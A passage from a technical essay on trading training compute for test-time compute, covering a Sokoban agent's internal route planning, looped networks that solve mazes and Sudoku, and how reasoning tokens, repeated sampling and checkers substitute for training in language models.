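| 2 | B2, C2 | B2, B3 | E3, E4 |
| 3 | B2, C2, D2 | B2, B3; B4 is blocked and turns negative | E2, E3, E4 |
| 4 | joined to the target and stronger | B2; B3 is erased | joined to the box |
| 5 | unchanged | B2 is erased | unchanged |

After two passes, B2 has equally strong arrows pointing right and down. If the agent had to push the box at this point, it might push it down and lose. In the third pass, the arrow on D2 leads to the one on E2, which completes the route. From the fourth pass on, the right arrow on B2 is stronger and suppresses the down arrow, which the negative value from B4 is also about to erase.

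If walls replace the dead end at B3 and B4, the agent has no wrong route left to reject, but it still needs three passes to complete the correct one. Making that route two squares longer would add one pass. In this level, the agent spends most of the waiting time covering the distance between the box and the target.

### Whether the agent searches

Bush and colleagues describe the agent's method as a parallel, two-way search that evaluates its plans. In some of their examples, the arrows first lead a box through a corridor where the agent couldn't get behind it to push, then switch to a longer route. In others, the arrows first lead two boxes to the same target, then lead one of them to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it.

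These are selected examples from handmade levels, and others fit less well. When the researchers removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five levels shown and kept the longer route in the other two. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper also includes a level in which the agent endlessly tries to put two boxes on the same target, so if it checks for such conflicts, it doesn't do so reliably.

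That paper concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in the strict sense of choosing between plans by their predicted value. The researchers saw the agent replace one plan with another, but they did not find it holding two plans at once or assigning a value to each.

The 2025 results settle part of this disagreement. The agent can hold two routes for the same box at once, and it drops routes that run into obstacles, much as Bush and colleagues thought. The results also make it less surprising that the agent's thinking time hardly depends on how much work a level takes the A* algorithm. A* examines positions one at a time, so extra alternatives lengthen its search, while the agent extends all its routes at once.

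The agent usually prefers short routes, seemingly because it completes them first and not because it compares the lengths of open routes, even though its training penalised every step. Taufeeque and colleagues started the agent's memory with two partial routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares from completion, the agent took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, it took the shorter one.

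Taufeeque and colleagues still see a resemblance to a value function, because targets strengthen routes and obstacles weaken them. They call the network a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. In their presentation slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, they say more cautiously that they identified "sort of a value function".

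The dispute is partly about what counts as "search". Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author of all three papers. There is good evidence that the agent rejects blocked routes, but none that it scores complete solutions and picks the best. The main gap is in explaining the order in which the agent moves the boxes. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, and Taufeeque and colleagues cannot yet explain how it decides when to switch. Comparing whole plans would be most useful for that decision, so the agent may do this in a way they have not yet found.

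### Whether this is inner trial

Inner trial requires less than search as the 2024 paper defines it. The agent must first form a candidate course of action, and it clearly does, since researchers can read its routes long before it follows them and can change its behaviour by changing those routes.

Next, it has to predict how the candidate would turn out, which the agent does only in a limited way. Its weights capture where a push will move a box and whether an obstacle is in the way, which amounts to part of a model of the game. This is enough to predict whether a route will fail at a wall or reach a target. Nobody has found the agent predicting the whole board after the route, or the reward the route would bring.

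The agent must also keep, change or drop the candidate because of the prediction. The best evidence for this is the experiment with negative values at walls. Making those values positive preserved the routes, which should not have happened if the agent were dropping them for an unrelated reason. The competition between two open routes is weaker evidence, because small differences in the weights can decide it even when both routes are equally good.

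Finally, all this has to happen before the agent acts. In the corridor levels, it starts with a plan that would block the corridor and changes it during the thinking steps, before touching a box. At other times it revises later parts of its plan after it has started moving, which still counts as long as it has not yet carried out those parts.

By this definition, the agent carries out a narrow kind of inner trial, in which it tests whether routes are open and drops those that are blocked. The evidence comes from reading and changing the agent's weights and activations, not from its improvement with extra steps.

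### Time to cover distance

A simpler process could produce the same improvement. A network that extended a single route by one square per pass, and never rejected anything, would also solve more levels after waiting, because distant boxes and targets could then affect its first move.

Bush and colleagues measured how waiting time depends on distance, using corridor levels like those described above. For corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps to solve at least half of the 80 levels of each length. Every four extra squares therefore took one more thinking step, which is three passes. They regard this as evidence of search, but one would also expect this result if a signal had to travel along the corridor.

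In these levels, a route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor over several steps, and the agent gives up its first plan when the route reaches the entrance. The waiting time depends mainly on how far the route has to grow, so the number of steps the agent needs is a poor measure of how many alternatives it considers.

The agent also has trouble with very long routes. For the 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels in which the agent has to push boxes through winding lanes. They replaced the network's final stage, which works only on 10×10 boards, with a simpler one that can handle boards of any size. The agent solved these levels up to 15×15 but failed from 16×16 upwards, however many thinking steps it had, which suggests that lack of time was not the only problem.

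The 2025 paper found the cause in the path channels. Their values fade as a route gets longer, because the network trained only on small boards and never needed to maintain very long routes. Extra passes could not strengthen this signal enough, but multiplying the weights that update and maintain the values by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25×25. With a factor of 1.4, however, the plan in one 40×40 level got stuck in a loop, and the agent could no longer back out of it to try another route.

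## Mazes and looped networks: repeating the same computation

The Sokoban agent extends possible routes and erases those that run into obstacles. Erasing alone is enough to solve a maze without loops. Dead-end filling, a standard method for solving mazes, starts by treating every open square as part of the answer. It then repeatedly closes every square that has only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. A path from start to goal would have to enter such a square on one side and leave on another, so the square cannot be on the path.

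In this invented maze, S is the start, G the goal and # a wall.

```
     A  B  C  D  E
1    S  .  .  .  .
2    #  #  .  #  .
3    .  .  .  #  .
4    .  #  .  #  .
5    .  #  #  #  G
```

| Pass | Squares closed | Wrong squares still open | Squares marked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 | 72% |
| 1 | A5, C4 | 5 | 80% |
| 2 | A4 | 4 | 84% |
| 3 | A3 | 3 | 88% |
| 4 | B3 | 2 | 92% |
| 5 | C3 | 1 | 96% |
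| 6 | C2 | 0 | 100% |

C3 has three open neighbours at first, so it stays open until both branches beyond it have closed. After six passes, only the path along the top row and down the right-hand side remains. Whether a square closes depends only on the squares next to it, so the method never traces a route to see where it leads.

The number of passes equals the length of the longest dead-end branch, here the six squares from A5 back to C2. Larger mazes usually have longer branches and so take more passes. Dead-end filling therefore needs more time on harder problems and gives better answers when it gets that time, even though it does not try out different paths.

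If only complete solutions count, the network scores 0 on this maze after five passes and 1 after six. The average score over many mazes with branches of different lengths would rise smoothly with more passes.

### Training on small mazes and testing on large ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) tested whether networks can learn a repeatable method from easy problems and then solve harder ones by running it for longer. The researchers trained recurrent networks to mark the path in pictures of 9×9 mazes. That size includes the walls, so each maze has only 5×5 cells. In training, the networks applied the same block of layers a small, fixed number of times. When they applied it more times at test time, they could also solve some 13×13 mazes.

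Such networks performed worse when run for much longer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) named this problem "overthinking" in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* and changed the design in two ways to prevent it. The earlier networks received the maze only once, before the first pass, so small distortions could build up in their internal copy of it. One change, which Bansal and colleagues call recall, was to feed the original maze in again at every pass.

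The earlier networks could also learn steps that suited only a particular pass, such as the fifth, because training always used the same number of passes. Bansal and colleagues therefore ran the network for a random number of passes, then trained it to reach the solution from that point in a random number of further passes. This favors steps that improve a half-finished answer at any pass.

The table gives the best accuracy of networks trained only on 9×9 mazes. The looped networks made at most 30 passes in training. The network without a loop was as deep as a looped network making 30 passes, but each layer had its own weights.

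| Network | 13×13 mazes solved | 59×59 mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| No loop | 38.2% | 0% |
| Loop, earlier design | 85.6% | 0% |
| Loop with recall | 99.9% | 82.7% |
| Loop with recall and new training | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The best design needed nearly 1,000 passes for the 59×59 mazes, about 33 times as many as in training. It solved 74 of 100 mazes of size 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. With 20,000 passes, it solved an 801×801 maze.

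These networks took at most eight hours to train on one graphics processor, so with repetition at test time, a small amount of training was enough to solve large mazes. The results do not show how much training compute the repetition replaced, because Bansal and colleagues did not train a network on large mazes for comparison. The network without a loop had far more weights but solved no 59×59 mazes, so extra weights could not replace the loop.

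Repetition helped less in chess. Bansal and colleagues trained networks on the 600,000 easiest puzzles in a collection and tested them on the next 100,000. The best looped design solved 82.7 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for an earlier looped design and 61.2 per cent for a network without a loop. On much harder puzzles, accuracy seemed to level off. This may be because harder chess puzzles require knowledge that a network doesn't learn from easy ones, whereas larger mazes mostly require more of the same steps.

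### What the maze networks learned

The FAR.AI study *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* trained a network of this kind on 9×9 mazes and showed its output after each of 40 passes on a 33×33 maze. Negative values seemed to spread from the dead ends along the corridors, while positive values spread from the start and goal. A junction got a value only after all but one of its branches had filled. *understanding mesa optimization using toy models* describes such a network's behaviour with the rule from the worked example, in which each pass closes squares that have one open neighbour.

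In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this description on 143,000 mazes. One of Bansal and colleagues' networks gave the same output as dead-end filling on 98.8 per cent of them, including many that both got wrong.

The shared errors occur in mazes with loops. If D3 in the worked example were open, there would be two equally short routes from C1 to E3, one along the top and one through C3. Dead-end filling would stop after four passes with both routes still open, because every remaining square on the loop would have at least two open neighbours. The network also left loops in its answers, and running it for more than 30 passes did not help. A system that compared complete routes could have chosen one.

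The network does not match dead-end filling exactly. In the training mazes, the start always had just one open neighbour. When Knutson and colleagues allowed more, the network's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 per cent, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes too.

Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9×9 mazes that included some loops. Even a tiny share of loops greatly improved overall accuracy but made the networks worse at extending their method to larger mazes. The researchers could not identify an algorithm that these networks followed. A network that does better on larger mazes when given more passes therefore hasn't necessarily learned a general method for solving mazes.

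### Settling on a fixed point

Once dead-end filling has found the path, another pass leaves the answer unchanged. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point. If f is the update that a network repeats, x the problem and z the network's internal state, a fixed point z* satisfies

z* = f(x, z*)

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a process *path independent* if it ends in the same way wherever it starts. Their example is the rule "add 1, then halve", which approaches 1 from any starting number. From 0 it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and from 9 it gives 5, 3 and 2. The rule "add 1" is not path independent, because its result depends on both the starting number and the number of passes. The square-root method is path independent only for positive starting numbers. From −1 it settles on −√2, another fixed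 point.

Anil and colleagues proposed that path independence lets a network use extra passes well. To measure it, they ran a network on two problems until it settled, then restarted each problem from the other's final state. They scored how closely the new final states matched the old ones in direction, with 1 meaning an exact match. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, even from starting states chosen to mislead it. A network with a score of 0.32 solved 87 per cent from its normal starting state and none from misleading ones.

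They also retrained 12 networks on a simpler task, in which the network reads a string of bits and outputs, after each one, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. Training with random starting states or random numbers of passes made the networks more path independent and more accurate on harder problems. Penalizing path independence had the opposite effect. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that path independence improves accuracy, though each change to training may also have affected accuracy in other ways.

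Some networks trained at a depth of only five layers performed poorly at that depth but perfectly when run for many more passes. They had learned a good update rule, even though training never ran it to the end.

A looped network can solve mazes without settling on a single internal state. Knutson and colleagues found that Bansal and colleagues' network usually ended up alternating between two states, both of which gave the correct path. One of Anil and colleagues' networks always settled on a single state but made more mistakes on the largest mazes.

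Settling also differs from testing a candidate. The square-root method stops at about 1.41421 because its rule gives the same number back, not because a forecast favoured that number over another. But settling does not rule out testing, because a search that examined every route in a maze would also reach the same answer wherever it began and stop changing it once finished.

### Looping a language model

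In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) adapted the design of the maze networks to language. Their model has eight layers. Two process the input, four form a block that repeats, and two produce the next token. As in the maze work, the block receives the input again at every pass, and the number of passes varies at random during training. At the training average of 32 passes, a token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

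The model has 3.5 billion weights, of which 1.5 billion are in the repeated block. Running that block 32 times takes about as much arithmetic as running an unlooped model with 32 × 1.5 + 2 = 50 billion weights. Accuracy improved with more passes up to about this amount of computation. It levelled off early on OpenBookQA (simple science questions) and later on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

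The figure of 50 billion measures the model's computation, not its ability. Geiping and colleagues report that the model can compete with open models that have more weights and more training data. Looping reduced the number of weights needed, but each training example still took a lot of computation because the model also made an average of 32 passes in training. To limit that computation, the researchers adjusted the weights using only the last eight passes.

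Koi-4B, a newer model with about 4 billion weights, improves a lot after far fewer passes. *One Model to Loop Them All* (October 2026) reports its estimated scores on a combined index of benchmarks.

| Passes through the loop | Index score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | level with Qwen3.5-4B, which is the same size |
| 2 | 26 | level with Gemma4-26B-A4B |
| 3 | 28 | |
| 4 | 29 | 3 points above Gemma4-26B-A4B |

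Three extra passes therefore made up for a 6.5-fold difference in total weights. But the Gemma model uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token (the "A4B" in its name), so Koi-4B may well do more arithmetic per token when it loops four times. As with tree search, the gains also shrink: the second pass added 8 points, the third 2 and the fourth 1.

Koi-4B also wrote shorter responses when it looped more. With two passes, each token took 1.36 times as long to produce, but responses had 0.78 times as many tokens, so a response took 6 per cent more time (1.36 × 0.78 ≈ 1.06). Looping may therefore have replaced some of the reasoning that the model would otherwise have written out, substituting one kind of test-time compute for another without any change in training.

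*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes the practical drawbacks of looping. The passes must run one after another, so each one adds delay. Standard software also stores information about earlier tokens separately for every pass, which multiplies the memory needed. Koi-4B can avoid this by storing only as much as one pass needs.

### Very small networks on hard puzzles

Looping has replaced far more weights in specialised puzzle solvers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) of 2025 has 27 million weights and uses two connected modules to repeatedly update an internal state. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) cites HRM's published score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid.

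ARC Prize, the organisation behind these puzzles, then examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The model scored 32 per cent on a partly secret set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Replacing its two-module design with an ordinary transformer of similar size made little difference. The outer loop, which repeatedly refined the answer, mattered much more, especially in training. MuZero also benefited from search mainly in training.

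Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified HRM to a single two-layer network with 7 million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, more than most of the language models of the time, with less than 0.01 per cent of their weights. ARC Prize describes the model as keeping an answer separate from its other internal state. If x is the puzzle, y the answer and z the working state, TRM alternates between two updates with the same network f:

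z ← f(z, y + x), several times

y ← f(y, z), once

The loop accounts for only part of the score. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 samples scored 10.75 percentage points higher than a single run. The network also receives a label that identifies the puzzle, and replacing this label with a blank or random one reduced accuracy to zero. The network's success therefore depends on puzzle-specific information learned in training, as well as on a general ability to refine answers.

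### Guessing at Sudoku

Individual puzzles may not improve as steadily with more passes as the average does. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied HRM on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its average error over all puzzles fell smoothly with each pass. On a single puzzle, the error typically fell quickly at first and then stayed level for many passes. After that, it either dropped suddenly to zero or never did.

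Ren and Liu measured a graded error over the whole grid, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain these jumps. Dead-end filling would improve at every pass by a similar measure. The jumps could still come from ordinary deduction, because one difficult step in a hard Sudoku may make the rest easy. But Ren and Liu also found puzzles on which the network settled completely on a wrong answer. They conclude that HRM "guesses" a fixed point and may get stuck there.

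HRM also failed on some puzzles with only one blank cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75 per cent of the time. It had been trained only on very hard puzzles, so it had little practice at leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent. Ren and Liu then gave the system more attempts at each puzzle by varying the input and exploiting random differences that arise in training, which, together with the added puzzles, raised accuracy to 96.9 per cent.

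*Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026) reports an even higher score from networks designed to settle on valid solutions. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme was 2.6 per cent for networks without a loop and more than 99 per cent for looped ones, which ran for the equivalent of up to 40,000 layers. The looped system can also start from several random states and combine the results. Its gains from extra computing correlated closely with how well it settled.

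Settling on a valid solution is difficult partly because a puzzle has many more wrong answers than right ones. *DART* (2026), which proposes a new way to train recurrent networks, identifies this imbalance as a key obstacle to solving harder problems than those seen in training.

### When correcting a draft becomes a trial

Repeated correction can also be seen as a kind of internal trial and error. A draft Sudoku grid is a candidate solution, and two 7s in the same row show that it is wrong. If a network changes the draft because of this conflict, it seems to do much the same as a person who tries a number, sees the conflict and rubs it out.

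But this view can easily include too much. The square-root method's update can also be written as

x − (x² − 2) / (2x)

where x² − 2 is the amount by which the square of the current guess misses 2. The method therefore also corrects a draft according to its error. If this counts as trial, so does a thermostat that turns up the heating when a room is too cold.

The looped networks' behaviour fits both descriptions. After 50 passes on one maze, Bansal and colleagues replaced a network's internal state with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall discarded the wrong path and solved the original maze in 97 to 100 per cent of cases. This would happen if a network tested its draft against the maze, but also if its update rule led to the right answer from any starting state.

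Ren and Liu's results give some evidence that HRM has no reliable test for whether a grid is correct. HRM sometimes stayed on a wrong grid even though it contained conflicts. Ren and Liu explain many of these wrong answers as local optima, grids where any small change would create more conflicts. A process that only makes small improvements can get stuck on such a grid, while one that rejected any grid with a conflict would move on.

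Researchers could separate the two possibilities by looking for an assessment of the draft inside the network. They could train a probe to read the number of conflicts from the activations, then change that signal while leaving the draft as it was. If the network changed a correct draft when the signal indicated conflicts, and kept a faulty one when it indicated none, its assessment would be determining whether it keeps the draft. The researchers would have to maintain the altered signal for several passes, because the network receives the puzzle again on each pass and could recompute the true number. Dead-end filling has no such signal to change, because only the open and closed squares affect its next pass.

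## Language models: replacing training with reasoning tokens

Jones measured an exchange rate in Hex by training about 200 similar networks and varying their search. Training that many language models would cost too much, so researchers mostly compare models that companies have already built. These models differ in size, data, design and release date as well as in training compute, and each difference can affect how many reasoning tokens a model needs to reach a given score.

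### Early estimates

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson collected evidence on such trades. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which lists the most compute each technique can trade, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training compute | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 |
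| Pruning (removing weights) | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | no figure | no figure |

Repeated sampling means generating many answers to a problem and keeping one. If answers are easy to check, a developer can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 by using a million times as much test-time compute. If they are hard to check, the developer can cut training compute by at most a factor of 10, which takes 28 times as much test-time compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson expected each technique to save about one order of magnitude of either training or test-time compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of magnitude of the other. They had no figure for chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering.

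*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports a more controlled comparison on competition mathematics, between one of Google's PaLM 2 models and another about 14 times as large. The larger model answered each question once. The smaller one could revise its answer several times, or search through possible solutions while a separately trained network scored each step.

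To make the comparison fair, they gave both models the same total compute. A model with N weights needs roughly 6N operations for each token of training and 2N for each token it generates. A model with M times as many weights therefore costs M times as much in both phases. For the same total, the smaller model can multiply its test-time compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number of training tokens. With M at 14, this gives a factor of about 258 if R is 0.16, 63 if R is 0.79, and only 16 if R is 22. The more people use a model, the less extra computing its smaller rival can afford on each question.

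Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the smaller model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On easy and medium questions, the smaller model with extra test-time compute generally did better than the larger one. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little and the larger model did better. Heavier use of the models also favoured the larger one, except on easy questions. They conclude that training compute and test-time compute are not exchangeable one to one.

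Two choices favoured the smaller model. The researchers gave the larger model no extra test-time compute, and they did not count the compute used to judge each question's difficulty, which determined how the smaller model tackled it.

### Tokens needed for the same score

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared published results for language models, including reasoning models, on four benchmarks. He or she grouped the results by estimated training compute and number of tokens generated, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. For models released in each half-year, additional tokens brought diminishing gains, and scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, although on most benchmarks that number has grown over time.

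The analysis also gives the rate at which reasoning tokens replace training compute. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens over the whole test, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla's headline figure of 1.4 orders of magnitude is wrong, because it would require a factor of 25.

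The corrected rate is almost the same as the rate of 15 in Hex. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because tokens are not operations. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so the exchange rate in operations depends on how the developer used the extra training compute.

| Use of ten times the training compute | Increase in weights | Exchange rate in operations |
|---|---|---|
| All on more data | none | 14.4 |
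| Split evenly between size and data | 3.2 times | 4.5 |
| All on a larger model | 10 times | 1.4 |

These rates come from dividing 14.4 by the increase in weights. The even split is the "Chinchilla" rule, which gives the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of training compute. Long reasoning has the opposite effect on the rate, because a token takes more arithmetic when more text comes before it. The smaller model writes more, so counting its tokens underestimates the operations it uses.

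The groups also contain models from different periods, so better training methods may account for part of the ratio. The training compute of most closed models is an estimate, and the figure of 14.4 comes from one score on one benchmark. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models with roughly a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens.

Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day allow a cleaner comparison. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, and gpt-oss-20b took just over a tenth as many. The larger model has over five times as many weights in total but uses 1.4 times as many for each token (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of more tokens varied widely between benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific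 programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast as the smaller model's with the logarithm of tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model's score rose faster.

Each of these slopes comes from only two settings of reasoning effort, so 5.15 is a rough figure. Still, if two models improve at different rates as they write more, no single factor converts one model's tokens into the other's. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that the smaller model gains more on easier benchmarks because it can already handle most of the problems.

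A larger model does not necessarily use fewer reasoning tokens either. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested one family of models on arithmetic and algorithmic problems of controlled size. Larger models solved larger problems, but the number of tokens did not depend systematically on model size. On problems that both a smaller and a larger model in this family can solve, the larger one therefore uses more compute to reach the same answer. The family may be unusual, since DeepSeek trained every model in it to imitate the reasoning of R1, a much larger model.

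### Newer models gain more from large budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared successive generations of models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The study ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, and also used AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably.

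AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows how much the token budget affects such comparisons. It estimates each model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for cybersecurity tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For models released over the past year, the trend in this measure is about 60 per cent steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Testing with a small budget therefore understates the difference between older and newer models.

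On these tasks, newer training seems to make extra tokens more useful, so an older model may not be able to catch up just by using more of them. It could if better training only reduced the number of tokens needed by a fixed proportion. The results do not show how much training compute a given number of tokens can replace, because newer models also benefit from better data and methods, and their developers rarely disclose how much compute they used.

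More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra compute helps most where a model can check its work, such as by running a program. These limits may also be changing. Tillman (2026) argues in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving with far more test-time compute per task than they used in training.

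### Many attempts and a checker

In repeated sampling, a simple formula gives the benefit of extra computing. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5 per cent, 20 attempts give a 64 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 100 attempts give 99.4 per cent.

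In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured "coverage", the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, a DeepSeek model repaired 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, coverage rose to 56 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for the best single-attempt result at the time. The projects' own tests could identify the successful repairs.

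The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using an average success rate across problems gives a result that is too high. Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another never. Its average rate is 25 per cent, for which the formula predicts 94 per cent coverage after ten attempts, but its coverage can never exceed 50 per cent. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, a small model solved 0.02 per cent of programming problems with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000, whereas the formula would have predicted 86 per cent.

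A much stronger model shows the same effect. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, gave GPT-6-Astra three attempts at each of 29 game-development tasks. The model solved 37.9 per cent of the tasks on the first attempt, 58.6 per cent within two and 62.1 per cent within three. The formula predicts 61.4 per cent for two attempts and 76.1 per cent for three. The model solved only one more task on the third attempt, which suggests that most of the remaining 11 were too hard for it, though 29 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

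In repeated sampling with a checker, the program around the language model does the trial and error. It collects candidate answers, tests each one and discards those that fail, while the model writes each attempt without any information about the others. More attempts raise coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) for any model that is sometimes right and whose answers vary, so a rise in coverage is not evidence that the model considers alternatives within an attempt.

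### Small models with many attempts

Brown and colleagues also compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion weights, at equal test-time compute. Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, so the larger one took roughly nine times as much training compute. On three mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model always had higher coverage because it could make many more attempts. The larger model's extra training compute therefore saved no test-time compute on these tasks. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better choice.

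Within a family of models, the coverage curves had similar slopes but started at different points on a logarithmic axis, so a better model needs fewer attempts, by a roughly constant factor, to reach the same coverage. This is closer to the regular exchange in Hex than to AISI's comparison of generations, where extra compute widened the gap between models.

A developer who expects to use repeated sampling can also plan for it in training. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 106 models with 5 to 901 million weights. They gave every model the same test-time compute, so smaller ones could make more attempts. At one training budget, they compared the best small models, trained on far more data than usual, with the best models under the Chinchilla rule.

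The small models had higher coverage on all eight tasks. On a simple reasoning test, a model with 37 million weights reached 57.9 per cent, compared with 18.4 per cent for one with 901 million. By the usual approximations, the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens and could make 27 attempts, while the large one was trained on 5 billion and could make one. The advantage remained after further training on particular tasks. But these models are tiny by current standards, and coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right.

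Training does not always reduce the need for repeated sampling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) examines reinforcement learning in which a checker rewards correct answers. This training can raise the success rate on a single attempt but lower the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. For example, suppose a model's success rate is 10 per cent on each of two problems, and training raises it to 90 per cent on one but lowers it to zero on the other. The average success rate for a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 per cent, while the expected share of problems solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50. The trained model is then better for someone who wants one answer, but someone with a reliable checker and plenty of compute would do better with the original.

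Amer, Dialameh and colleagues report in *FLOP-Efficient Training* that a partly trained model given extra test-time compute can match or exceed the accuracy of the fully trained model, with substantially less training.

### Without a reliable checker

Without a checker, a system can take the most common answer or let another trained model choose. Brown and colleagues found that accuracy under both methods rose more slowly than coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. When a Llama model with 8 billion weights went from 100 to 10,000 attempts at mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the accuracy of the chosen answers rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

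The same problem appears in newer work. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage, the share of hard problems with at least one correct attempt, from 60.3 to 68.9 per cent, but the accuracy of the answers the system chose stayed at about 38 per cent.

A checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits the gain, as *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) notes, citing Stroebl and colleagues. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the system stops at the first accepted answer. The chance that this answer is right is

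p / (p + (1 − p)f)

If both p and f are 5 per cent, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is 51 per cent. More attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they do not raise this chance. If p is 1 per cent, the chance falls to 17 per cent. A system makes the most attempts on its hardest problems, where an accepted answer is least likely to be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites research on unit tests in which the best number of attempts is often small for this reason.

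### The cheapest split

A developer pays for training once and for test-time compute on every problem. Let T be the training compute, S the test-time compute per problem and n the number of problems over the model's lifetime. If the exchange rate is constant, an equal-performance curve has the form

S = kT^(−a)

where k is now a constant set by the level of performance. Ten times the training divides S by 10^a, so an exchange rate of 10 means that a is 1, and the Hex rate of 15 means that a is about 1.18.

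The total cost is T + nS, or T + nkT^(−a). It is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

1 − a·n·k·T^(−a−1) = 0

Multiplying by T gives

T = a·n·k·T^(−a) = a·n·S

Total compute is therefore lowest when training uses *a* times as much compute as all later use of the model. When *a* is near 1, the two should use about the same amount.

For example, take a program with an exchange rate of 10 that reaches some rating with 10¹⁵ operations of training and 10⁹ per move. If it will play a million moves, play also takes 10¹⁵ operations in total, so this split uses the least compute. For 100 million moves, the developer would minimise total compute by training ten times as much, which reduces the compute per move to 10⁸ operations and again makes the compute for training and play equal. Training twice the ideal amount raises the total by only 25 per cent, but training ten times the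 ideal amount makes it about five times as large.

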